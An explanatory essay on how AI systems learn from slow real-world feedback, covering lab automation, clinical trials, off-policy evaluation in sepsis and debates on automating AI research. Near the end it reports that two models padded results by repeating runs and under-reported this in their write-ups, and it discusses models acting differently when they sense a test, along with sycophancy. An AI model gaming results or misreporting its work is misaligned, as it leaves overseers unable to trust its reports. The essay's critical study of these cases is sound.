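A language model can also use results without being trained on them, by reading them before it designs the next experiment. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted a cheaper recipe for making proteins with the contents of broken-up cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed plates of recipes, robots mixed them and let them react for about 20 hours, and GPT-5 then received the measurements as a file.

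The project tested 36,000 recipes in six rounds over six months. The cost of a standard protein fell from $698 per gram, the best published figure, to $422. GPT-5's share of this 40% reduction is unclear, because results improved sharply after the researchers made several changes before the fourth round. They improved the DNA and the cell extract, gave GPT-5 internet access and data-analysis software, and showed it the paper describing the recipe it had to beat.

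At the published recipe's $1,676 per litre, the ingredients for each 20-microlitre reaction cost about three cents, roughly the cost of an attempt in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run. That excludes the plates, the robots and the building, but it shows that a physical experiment can be inexpensive if it is small enough and thousands are run together.

A model retains what it learns from reading results only while they remain in its context, whereas a change to its weights carries over to later tasks. *LabApprentice* (2026) takes one approach in between. The model's weights stay fixed, but it writes programs for laboratory robots, checks each step against instrument readings and saves the programs for later experiments.

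A model can choose experiments well while learning little from their results. *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the results help, using records of CRISPR screens, experiments that disable or alter many genes to see which ones affect, say, a cell's growth. A model picked 100 genes per round for ten rounds, trying to find as many genes with an effect ("hits") as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.71 times as many hits as random picking when it saw the results of earlier rounds, and 4.38 times as many when it didn't. The results therefore accounted for only about 9% of its advantage over chance, and the rest came from what it already knew about biology.

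### The comparison with Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation, the method that competed with trained policies on particle accelerators, was designed for experiments that are too expensive to repeat often. For every untested option $x$, its statistical model gives a predicted result $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. One common rule is to try the option with the highest

$$\mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

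where $\kappa$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. Suppose one recipe has a predicted yield of 60, give or take 2, and another has 55, give or take 10. With $\kappa = 1$ they score 62 and 65, so the laboratory tries the second. It will probably yield less, but the result will teach the model more.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared statistical methods with five leading language models on seven sets of existing measurements, including proteins, chemical reactions and catalysts. The language models beat the best statistical method on two of the seven sets, but no language-model set-up beat the statistical methods overall. Knowing the chemistry was worth about one batch of experiments on average (95% interval −0.2 to 2.6 batches).

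The language models were poor at exploring. They mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning, but then chose options close to those already tested. They also changed their beliefs too much in response to new data. A tool that supplied the statistical model's uncertainty estimates only partly corrected this.

Other comparisons disagree. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (2025) favours language models on six sets of chemical reactions. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) found that the language models it tested did not use experimental feedback. In the gene screens, a Bayesian method that started afresh on each screen found 2.59 times as many hits as chance, and Gemini did much better. The number of options probably explains part of the disagreement. A thousand tests cover only about 5%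 of the genes in a screen, so the starting point matters a lot, and a language model has read about many of the genes. Newer models may also learn better from feedback, as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 suggests.

Edwards and colleagues got their best result when a language model chose the genes for the first three rounds and a small network called AssayFormer took over once there were results to learn from. This combination found 5.67 times as many hits as chance, compared with 4.83 for AssayFormer alone. These are averages over only 20 test screens, but each screen came from a later period than the training data.

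AssayFormer was trained with reinforcement learning on 1,349 finished screens. It picked genes and received a reward based on the original experiment's results, so training needed no new laboratory work. This stage raised its score from 3.83 to 4.83. Adding screens helped throughout the range tested, while making the network almost 40 times larger hardly helped, so the supply of finished experiments was the main limit.

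Old genetic screens make good simulators because the original researchers tested nearly every gene, so the record usually contains the result for whichever gene the policy picks.

### Learning from 79 people

A learner gets far fewer attempts in a medical trial. Oralytics is a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the learner that decides when the app should send a prompt. It makes two decisions a day, each an hour before the person usually brushes, and a sensor in the toothbrush records any brushing that follows.

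*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) reports that the main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, each taking part for 70 days. At two decisions per participant per day, that makes 11,060 decisions in ten months, about as many as the requests Cursor's Tab handles in two and a half seconds.

With so little data, the first choice is whether to learn about each person separately or pool everyone's data. Suppose each brushing session is either good or bad, about half are good, and the app sends a prompt before half of them. By the formula for comparing two success rates, 140 decisions for one person are enough to reliably detect only an effect of 24 percentage points or more. Pooling everyone's decisions lowers this to 2.7 points, though that figure is a little optimistic because decisions about the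 same person aren't independent. Pooling can miss differences between people, since prompts may help one person and annoy another, but an algorithm that treated everyone separately would learn almost nothing by the end of the trial.

The model also has to be simple, because a neural network with thousands of weights would mostly fit noise. A formula with a handful of weights, for things like the time of day and recent brushing, has a chance of capturing a real pattern.

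*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that about five people joined the trial every two weeks. The policy changed once a week, so later participants could benefit from data from earlier ones.

Exploration requires both a lower and an upper limit on the probability of sending a prompt. With limits of, say, 20% and 80%, the learner keeps testing both prompting and not prompting, and nobody gets a prompt every time. The probabilities are also known exactly, which makes the data much more useful for evaluating other policies later.

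A trial also needs a protocol that the researchers fix in advance and an ethics board approves, so the researchers can't try 20 learning rates on the participants and keep the best. The Oralytics team tried its algorithm on ten people first, and it had records from an earlier study of 32 people over 28 days. But as *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) notes, the app sent no prompts in that study. The records could show how people brush, but any simulator built from them had to assume how a prompt would change their brushing.

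The trial gave the learning app to every participant, so it can't show whether they brushed better than they would have with a fixed schedule of prompts. Trella and colleagues planned a randomised second phase to start in spring 2025.

### One record in 1,024

Hospitals already have records of enormous numbers of treatment decisions. Using them to estimate how a new policy would perform is called *off-policy evaluation*. Researchers can use the same probability ratios as online companies do, but a treatment with $H$ decisions has one ratio per decision, and the weight of a patient's record is their product:

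$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $s_t$ is the patient's condition at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the treatment the doctor gave.

Suppose the new policy always recommends one treatment, and doctors choose the same one half the time. The ratio for each decision is 2 if they agree and 0 if they don't. After ten decisions, about one record in 1,024 agrees throughout and has a weight of 1,024, while the rest have a weight of zero. Out of 10,000 patients, about ten have records with nonzero weight. If eight of those ten survived, the true survival rate could be from about 44% to 97%.

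| How often doctors match the new policy | Records left from 10,000 after 10 decisions | After 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | Almost certainly none |
| 80% | 1,074 | 115 |
| 90% | 3,487 | 1,216 |
| 95% | 5,987 | 3,585 |

Records are therefore most informative about policies that are close to current practice, which have the least room to improve on it. They are also much better suited to single decisions than to sequences of them. If doctors already split evenly between two treatments and there is only one choice to make, half of the 10,000 records remain usable.

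Real policies rarely produce such neat weights, so researchers calculate an *effective sample size*,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which equals the number of patients when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 as a single patient dominates. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6. The largest weight was almost $10^{15}$.

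### The treatment of sepsis

The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from records concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, adjusting the doses repeatedly. In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a policy learned from intensive-care records. It appeared to do better than the doctors when evaluated by importance weighting.

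*Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) applied the same kind of estimate to a policy that never gives the drugs. That policy also appeared better than the doctors and, if anything, better than the AI Clinician.

*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains how this can happen. Suppose 800 patients have mild sepsis, of whom 95% survive, and 200 have severe sepsis, of whom 50% survive. Overall survival is 86%. Suppose also that doctors left some mild patients untreated but treated every severe one. The only records that match a policy of never treating then come from mild patients, so the policy's estimated survival rate is 95%.

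In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski's team defended its work against criticism by Jeter and colleagues. The team saw no sign that the method favoured the AI Clinician by selecting the least sick patients. But it agreed that little can be inferred where the policy and the doctors differ, and called off-policy evaluation "a very difficult problem". The result for the never-treat policy shows that a good score from this kind of estimate is weak evidence that a policy is good, though it doesn't prove that the AI Clinician is bad.

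Later studies have tried to make the weights less extreme. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) capped the product at $1.438^H$ for $H$ decisions, which is about 38 for ten decisions instead of 1,024. It also mixed some of the doctors' behaviour into the new policy so that fewer records would have a weight near zero. Both steps reduce noise, but the estimate no longer describes exactly the policy the researchers set out to test.

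Capping the ratio at each step doesn't always help enough. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) capped it at 20, but one neural-network policy still had an effective sample size of 1.0 out of 500, with a single patient carrying more than 99.9% of the weight. A learned simulator can instead predict the new policy's outcomes, but the simulator has to extrapolate to treatments that doctors never gave. The paper therefore warns that its estimates are not treatment effects or changes in mortality.

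Even a huge set of records may omit the reasons for the doctors' choices. A doctor who sees that a patient looks worse than the chart suggests may give a higher dose. If that patient dies, the records make the higher dose look harmful. Adding more patients doesn't remove this problem, which is called *confounding*. In the stroke study, two methods of estimating the policy's improvement disagreed by far more than the researchers allowed, but agreed closely after the researchers adjusted the reward for confounding. The adjustment can only account for recorded factors, so both methods could still be wrong in the same way.

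Oralytics avoids this problem in its own data. Its algorithm decided whether to send each prompt at random, with known probabilities, so no hidden factor affected who received one.

### Cost, delay and ethics

Learning from experiments in laboratories and clinics is slow for reasons that vary by setting. Experiments may be expensive, take a long time or cause harm.

Cost mainly limits how many attempts can run at once. More robots would have let GPT-5 test more recipes in each round, and ten times as many participants would have given Oralytics 110,600 decisions to learn from. This part of the gap is already shrinking in laboratories because thousands of small reactions can share one set of machines.

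Delay limits how many times a learner can use one result to choose the next experiment. The enzyme laboratory could complete 52 weekly rounds in a year. R1-Zero's 10,400 updates took 198 hours, and at one a week they would take 200 years. Laboratories need far fewer rounds because they learn more from each one, as the gains from four rounds show. Some of the delay is avoidable. The GPT-5 project averaged a month per round, although each reaction took about a day, so better organisation and more machines could have saved most of that time. They couldn't shorten the 70 days each person spent in the Oralytics trial or speed up a patient's recovery.

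Ethical limits on which actions a learner may try are the largest part of the gap in treating sepsis. Even if treatment were free and its effects appeared at once, a hospital couldn't withhold drugs from severely ill patients to see what happens. Ten times as many records wouldn't help either, because they would contain the same choices by the same kinds of doctors. Researchers can randomise patients when doctors don't know which of two treatments is better, and a learner could experiment within the same limit. Oralytics had much more freedom because a badly timed prompt does little harm, so the app could experiment on each person twice a day.

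## What follows if real outcomes are the bottleneck

Several AI companies are trying to build systems that can do AI research. A common forecast is that each generation would then build a better one, and that within a year or so AI would surpass people at nearly everything. Critics argue that even a brilliant AI would have to act in the world and wait for the results, as the enzyme laboratory had to wait a week for each round.

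### Why deployment might set the pace

The best-known version of this argument is an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which Steve Newman summarises in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. Their essay divides progress into four stages: someone invents a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. The early stages depend on feedback from the later ones, so invention can't get far ahead of use.

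Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, since both improved through a feedback loop. Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which was then used to improve the cars. AlphaZero's loop ran inside a computer, and it surpassed every human chess player within hours, but the cars had to drive on real roads, and their progress took more than two decades.

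Real use also exposes errors that a developer's own tests miss. Epic, a hospital software company, built a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hard limits on how fast AI can learn about medicine or economic policy, because societies probably won't let developers rapidly expand experiments on people. They also think societies shouldn't allow this.

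Narayanan summarized the argument in a slide titled "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation." But in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, he and Kapoor say they expect AI to affect society slowly even if its abilities improve quickly. Rising test scores are therefore not evidence against their main thesis, though they can be evidence against the narrower claim that the abilities themselves develop only through use.

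The one-bit limit supports that narrower claim. An agent that spends a month on a project and then learns only whether it succeeded gets at most one bit of information for the month's work. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar complaint about doing "all that work just to learn a single scalar outcome", according to *Missing learning loop for LLMs* (2025), a blog post about his remarks. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* describes an optimistic case in which better algorithms identify which of several million tokens contributed to the outcome. The agent would then learn more from each project, but the project would still take a month.

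Developers may not know in advance which tasks an agent should practise. In a talk described by AI Engineer (2026), Will Brown says teams discover what people want from an agent only as people use it.

### Reed's "Goodhart Singularity"

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) applies the argument to AI that improves itself. Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they practise, and that for most jobs AI companies have nothing for them to practise on. The internet is full of code, the actual product of programming, but for most other work it offers descriptions and advice, with no record of the steps. Training on such text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. As an example, Reed writes that "there is no Github for closing a Series B", a round of investment in a young company.

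Reed argues that a learner that needs less data wouldn't solve this problem, because even a very efficient learner learns nothing from no data. He gives two reasons why simulation wouldn't solve it either. The first is that an AI shut in a data centre could measure its progress only with benchmarks, and by Goodhart's law a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The result would be a "Goodhart Singularity", in which test scores soar without a matching rise in real ability. The second reason, which he calls more speculative, is that markets generate new information. Millions of customers reveal what they want by choosing, and a simulator can't copy that information before they have chosen.

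Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a standard set of software bugs. Xiaomi's audits found similar problems. The automatic score can still track progress despite these errors. For example, if it doubles from 40% to 80% and maintainers would accept half of the passing solutions in both cases, the share of all solutions they would accept also doubles, from 20% to 40%. Reed's scenario requires maintainers to accept a smaller share of the passing solutions as the score rises. A developer could check this by having maintainers review a sample of solutions from each new model.

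The claim that the data don't exist is a convincing argument that an AI's knowledge is limited before deployment, but a weaker argument that it would learn slowly afterwards. The first ten attempts at a new kind of job produce ten records, and an efficient learner would get much more out of them than current systems do.

Reed's market argument also applies to people. A founder can't look up whether customers will like a product nobody has sold before, yet some founders guess better than others and correct their mistakes sooner. An AI would only need to do this better than its competitors. Simulation can help a little, provided the simulator has learned from real users, as Suh and colleagues found.

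Reed proposes board games as a test of whether written advice is enough. In his experience, Claude wrote well about the card game Dominion but played it poorly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models have since improved at Slay the Spire, a video game that also involves deck-building. Within six months, they went from struggling at the game to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. This is evidence against a lasting gap between describing a game and playing it, but it doesn't refute Reed's claim about practice, because developers may have trained the newer models on similar games.

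### Fewer rounds or shorter ones

Suppose a skill takes $K$ rounds of trying something, seeing the result and revising the approach. If each result takes a time $d$ to arrive, learning the skill takes about

$$T \approx K \cdot d$$

ignoring the computing time between rounds.

| Wait for each result | 20 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, for a set of software tests | 3 hours 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
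| A week, for a batch of enzymes | 20 weeks | 3 weeks |
| A month, for a business project | 20 months | 3 months |
| A year, for a glued joint that has to last | 20 years | 3 years |

Most replies to the deployment argument are reasons to expect a small $K$. An AI might already have most of the necessary knowledge, transfer skills from tasks that a computer can check, or learn quickly on the job. Running many copies adds attempts to each round. None of these shortens $d$, because a joint still takes just as long to age. A company can shorten $d$ by rewarding a quick proxy, such as clicks instead of sales, but optimizing the proxy may then stop improving the real outcome (Goodhart's law).

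### How much is left to learn on the job

Pretraining already greatly reduces the number of attempts a model needs, as it did for Xu's robots and in the gene-screening experiments. If models know most of what a job requires before they start, the lack of practice data matters little.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (also circulated as *The sample efficiency black hole*), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that AI has become much better at learning from limited data. He argues that recent progress has come mainly from more and better data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, he points out. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience count as training.

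According to a summary by Web Directions, Patel still thinks that such data-hungry systems could automate office work and perhaps AI research, because developers can train a system once and run many copies of it. Suppose a skill takes ten million hours of experience to learn, and ten million copies then use it. That is one hour of experience per copy, whereas each teenager would need 20 hours of driving practice.

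The saving disappears when a skill is useful in only one place. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also by Patel, gives the example of recognising macrophages, a type of immune cell, on slides that one laboratory prepares in its own way. Training separately for each such skill would take more work than it saved. Human workers are valuable partly because they can learn such skills from a short explanation.

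The disagreement therefore depends on how much of a job is the same everywhere. Tests on real work provide partial evidence about this. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from their own organisation, such as designing graphics and planning research. The leading models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee. But a new human hire might also fall short in the first week. A more informative test would give a model similar tasks for three months, with the feedback an employee gets, and measure how fast it improves.

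### Whether skills and learning methods transfer

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, is the most direct reply to Reed. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. Forethought argues that if AI designed a much more efficient learning algorithm inside a data centre, the algorithm would very likely work on real tasks too. It bases this on other learning methods that work in more than one domain. AlphaZero's algorithm mastered both chess and Go. The transformer, the design behind language models, was made for text but also handles sound and images. Human learning evolved among hunters, but people can also use it to understand string theory.

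These examples show that learning methods transfer, not that skills do. AlphaZero used the same algorithm for chess and Go, but it had to play millions of games of each. If only the method transfers, an AI working outside the data centre still needs experience in every new field, though perhaps much less of it.

Evidence is mixed on whether training a model on one kind of task improves it at others. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same mathematics problems, and on other tasks one often improved while the other got worse. Reed adds that companies build practice environments to address one failure at a time, which they would have little reason to do if training on a few environments improved everything else.

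The evidence on learning methods is better. DayDreamer's robot learned to walk in an hour using a world-model method that had first succeeded in simulated tasks. But Vandergrift and colleagues found that an algorithm tuned for 128 copies of a game learned less well with only one copy. A method developed in simulators is more likely to work in the real world if its designers restrict it to the conditions it will face there, with one copy, no resets and a limited number of attempts.

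Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms is better without a varied set of real problems. Forethought replies that the researchers will have some real tasks to check against. They can also use unfamiliar games kept hidden from the learner, as ARC-AGI-3 does. Hidden games can test how quickly an algorithm works out new rules, but not how well it learns from results that take a year to arrive and depend partly on luck.

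### Learning within a task

A system that learns while it works doesn't need a new training run for each laboratory's slides. GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games this way. Epoch AI uses obscure games to measure this ability and expects it to matter for work, because a model that is bad at a job at first could still learn it.

This is probably the strongest reply to the deployment argument, since it removes the need for thousands of examples. It's less clear how well it works when feedback is slow and noisy. ARC's games give immediate, predictable feedback, whereas language models had trouble learning from Akke and colleagues' biochemical data. Newer models may do better, and repeating those tests with the models that solved ARC-AGI-3 would be a cheap way to find out.

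### Ten thousand copies

Copies of a model can share their experience, while a person's experience stays mostly with that person. If each copy finishes one project a month, telling a 52% success rate from 50% takes 16 years with 100 copies and two months with 10,000.

Copies that work at the same time, however, face the same economy, the same competitors and often the same customers. If the results of any two projects have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ projects measure the average success rate only as precisely as

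$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A correlation of just 0.01 reduces 10,000 projects to about 99, and no number of extra copies can raise the figure above 100. Comparing two policies in the same month avoids much of this problem, because a good month helps both. But it can't show whether the better policy would also win in a recession.

Copies also can't share what customers keep private. Newman mentions trade secrets and habits that nobody in a company has written down, and Reed expects that AI companies will have to persuade customers to hand over their data. The robot fleet and Cursor show that pooling works when one company controls the machines or the software. There is less evidence for cases where competing firms or hospitals own the best records.

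### AI that deploys itself

A more radical reply is that sufficiently advanced AI would remove the obstacles to its own use. It could study a company's work, propose how to help, train alongside the staff and answer the managers' objections, as a very good consultant does. It could also lobby against rules that slowed it down. Newman mentions a milder version, in which a few bold adopters gain such an advantage that others have to follow, much as Uber expanded by defying taxi laws.

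Past adoption supports both sides. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But because most people used it only occasionally, it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are old and describe tools that people had to learn to use, so they are weak evidence about an AI that could do the adapting itself.

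Even if the argument is right, it applies only to how soon attempts can begin. A persuasive AI might get a hospital to start a trial in a week instead of a year. But the patients would recover at the usual speed, and the hospital would still have to refuse treatments it expected to be harmful.

### The Era of Experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, agree that AI has to learn from the world, but they see this as an opportunity. According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, they divide recent AI into three eras. AlphaGo belonged to an era of simulation and GPT-3 to an era of human data. They date the third, the era of experience, from 2024, when DeepMind's AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They expect future agents to learn over long periods from a continuous stream of experience,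 with rewards from the environment instead of from a person's prior judgement of each action.

AlphaProof is an odd first example because it learned from a proof checker, which needs very little time or compute to test each attempt. Its success shows that models can go beyond human examples when experience is quick and easy to get, but not that they can do so when experience is slow.

The proposal also leaves open how to choose the reward. Silver and Sutton suggest a high-level objective that represents what people want, and a lower-level function that selects and combines measurements from the world to serve it. A health assistant, for instance, might combine readings of sleep and heart rate, and change how much each one counts when its user complains of feeling worse. Deniz objects in *Experience Is More Than Reward* that they don't explain how this would work, such as which measurement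 should take priority when two conflict. OpenAI's sycophantic update illustrates the risk of choosing badly, since its reward from users' thumbs-up was also a measurement of the world.

### AI research as a test case

AI research falls between work that can be simulated and work that has to be tested in the real world. Every experiment runs on a computer, and researchers can restart from the same code repeatedly, but one attempt can take days and a lot of hardware. Sample tasks from OpenRSI, a project that tests AI agents on model development, take between 5,815 and 20,864 GPU-hours per run. At the $2 per GPU-hour implied by DeepSeek's figures, the largest run costs about $42,000, roughly a million times as much as one attempt in the R1-Zero run.

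Agents do research well when the results can be scored automatically. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had them train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. They started from a method that took 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed record is 2,600. Anthropic had nine agents work in parallel on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In both projects the agents reportedly did better than the human work chosen for comparison.

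Companies also say that their AI models contribute heavily to their own research. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. Anthropic says people make fewer than 10% of the decisions about direction in its work with Claude. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) concludes that AI can already automate programming, which it calls "a major component of AI R&D".

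Two tests of whole research projects produced much weaker results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method, giving each model 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They compared the results with SDPO, Hübotter and colleagues' method for learning from written feedback, which neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training. When they adjusted for the slowdown and left out gains from repeated runs, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

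Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will look about 1.5 points better than average. Both models acknowledged this in their records. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely.

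The training data for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included SDPO. They still didn't fully match it, so part of the difficulty is carrying out an idea as well as coming up with it.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on research without an automatic score. The agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected. But when the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference, they rejected both, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

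The agents' initial ideas resembled the authors' own. The agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up the ambitious ideas within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course. A rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. R&D World reports that it also spent its whole budget in just over two days, leaving about 100 hours unused.

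These studies are very small, the graders in the second one knew that an AI had written the papers, and the models are no longer the newest. A November update from the evaluation organisation METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

Expert verdicts on research projects are harder to obtain than the computing power to run them. A project of 3,000 GPU-hours costs about $6,000, so 10,000 of them would cost $60 million, which a leading company could afford. With 1,000 running at once for six days each, all 10,000 would finish in 60 days. But if an expert needs two days to judge each resulting paper, judging them all would take about 80 years of expert work.

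An AI reviewer could replace the experts if it could tell good research from bad. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such a reviewer could drive fast progress through reinforcement learning, since their AI reviewers seemed better at finding flaws than the agents were at avoiding them. But both papers were bad, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. A reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate but would be useless for training.

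### Checkable skills first

If learning depends on fast and reliable feedback, models should acquire abilities roughly in order of how quickly and reliably the results can be checked. They should learn to write formal proofs and programs with good tests before they learn to judge which research question is worth a year of work or whether a product is safe to release. The exceptions will be skills that pretraining already supplies or that carry over from checkable work.

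For safety, the worrying case is a system that is very capable but has poor judgement about what to do. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could do all the engineering but couldn't tell when the evidence was too weak. In computer security, a program can check whether an attack broke into a test machine, but not whether developing the attack was wise. AI may also speed up capabilities research more than safety research if capabilities research has better ways to score results. Anthropic's nine agents show that some safety problems can be scored too. However, their problem was how a weak model can supervise a strong one, which is only a substitute for people supervising something cleverer than themselves, and the score doesn't measure how good a substitute it is.

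Reed thinks policymakers may be paying too much attention to what AI companies do with models internally, because wide-ranging superintelligence would have to develop in public, which he finds reassuring. Developing in public would give society more warning, but it's a poor reason to stop watching the laboratories. An AI could become dangerous at hacking, for example, by practicing on simulated networks before any customer had used it.

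Learning after release creates a different gap in oversight. Epoch AI points out that tests before release could miss a dangerous ability that a model later acquires through use. A model that does much of its learning after release therefore also needs much of its testing then.

A shortage of real outcomes also gives companies a reason to deploy systems before they are good, to collect the data that would improve them. Patients, customers or employees would then suffer from the mistakes. Organisations that hold detailed records of their work would gain bargaining power, and Reed suggests that they use it. He also thinks AI companies may take over whole lines of business to get the experience directly, which would leave fewer outsiders able to report what goes wrong.

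### Failures too rare or too serious to practise on

Suppose a shortcut raises the reward by 0.01 per task but causes a disaster once in 100,000 tasks. Training will discourage the shortcut only if the penalty for a disaster is greater than

$$\frac{0.01}{0.00001} = 1{,}000$$

Even with a larger penalty, the learner would rarely see a disaster. A batch of 25,000 attempts, the size Xiaomi used, would contain no disasters 78% of the time, even if every attempt took the shortcut. Most updates would therefore make the shortcut more likely. When a disaster did occur, its huge penalty would dominate the update and discourage everything else the learner had done in that attempt.

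Running more copies helps with failures that are rare but tolerable. By the rule of three, showing that a failure happens less than once in a million month-long projects requires three million projects without that failure, which would take 10,000 copies 25 years. If a failure could kill thousands of people, even one is unacceptable, so developers have to rely on near misses, simulations and reasoning about causes.

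Another weakness of simulated disasters is that a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it would outside. It may also behave worse, as Cursor's engineers found. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation, partly because hiding it from capable models is becoming infeasible.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

Since developers can't let a model practise on real catastrophes, they need good behaviour learned in harmless situations to carry over to dangerous ones. Some of Anthropic's experiments are encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though advising someone else is a different task from resisting temptation. It also helped to train the models on documents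 explaining how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well.

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at the same company, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models directly on cases like those in the test. This improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. That is the narrow learning Lindsey describes, and a developer would expect it from training a model on a benchmark. Explaining the reasons for good behaviour seems to generalise further than rewarding examples of it, at least in those models.

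Fictional dilemmas can't establish how a model will act when it controls real money or machinery. Minor failures in deployed products could provide better evidence, because they are real and happen often enough to measure. If models that do well on the dilemmas also make fewer deliberately broken tool calls, or hide fewer failed experiments, developers would have some reason to trust the training in situations that nobody can rehearse.
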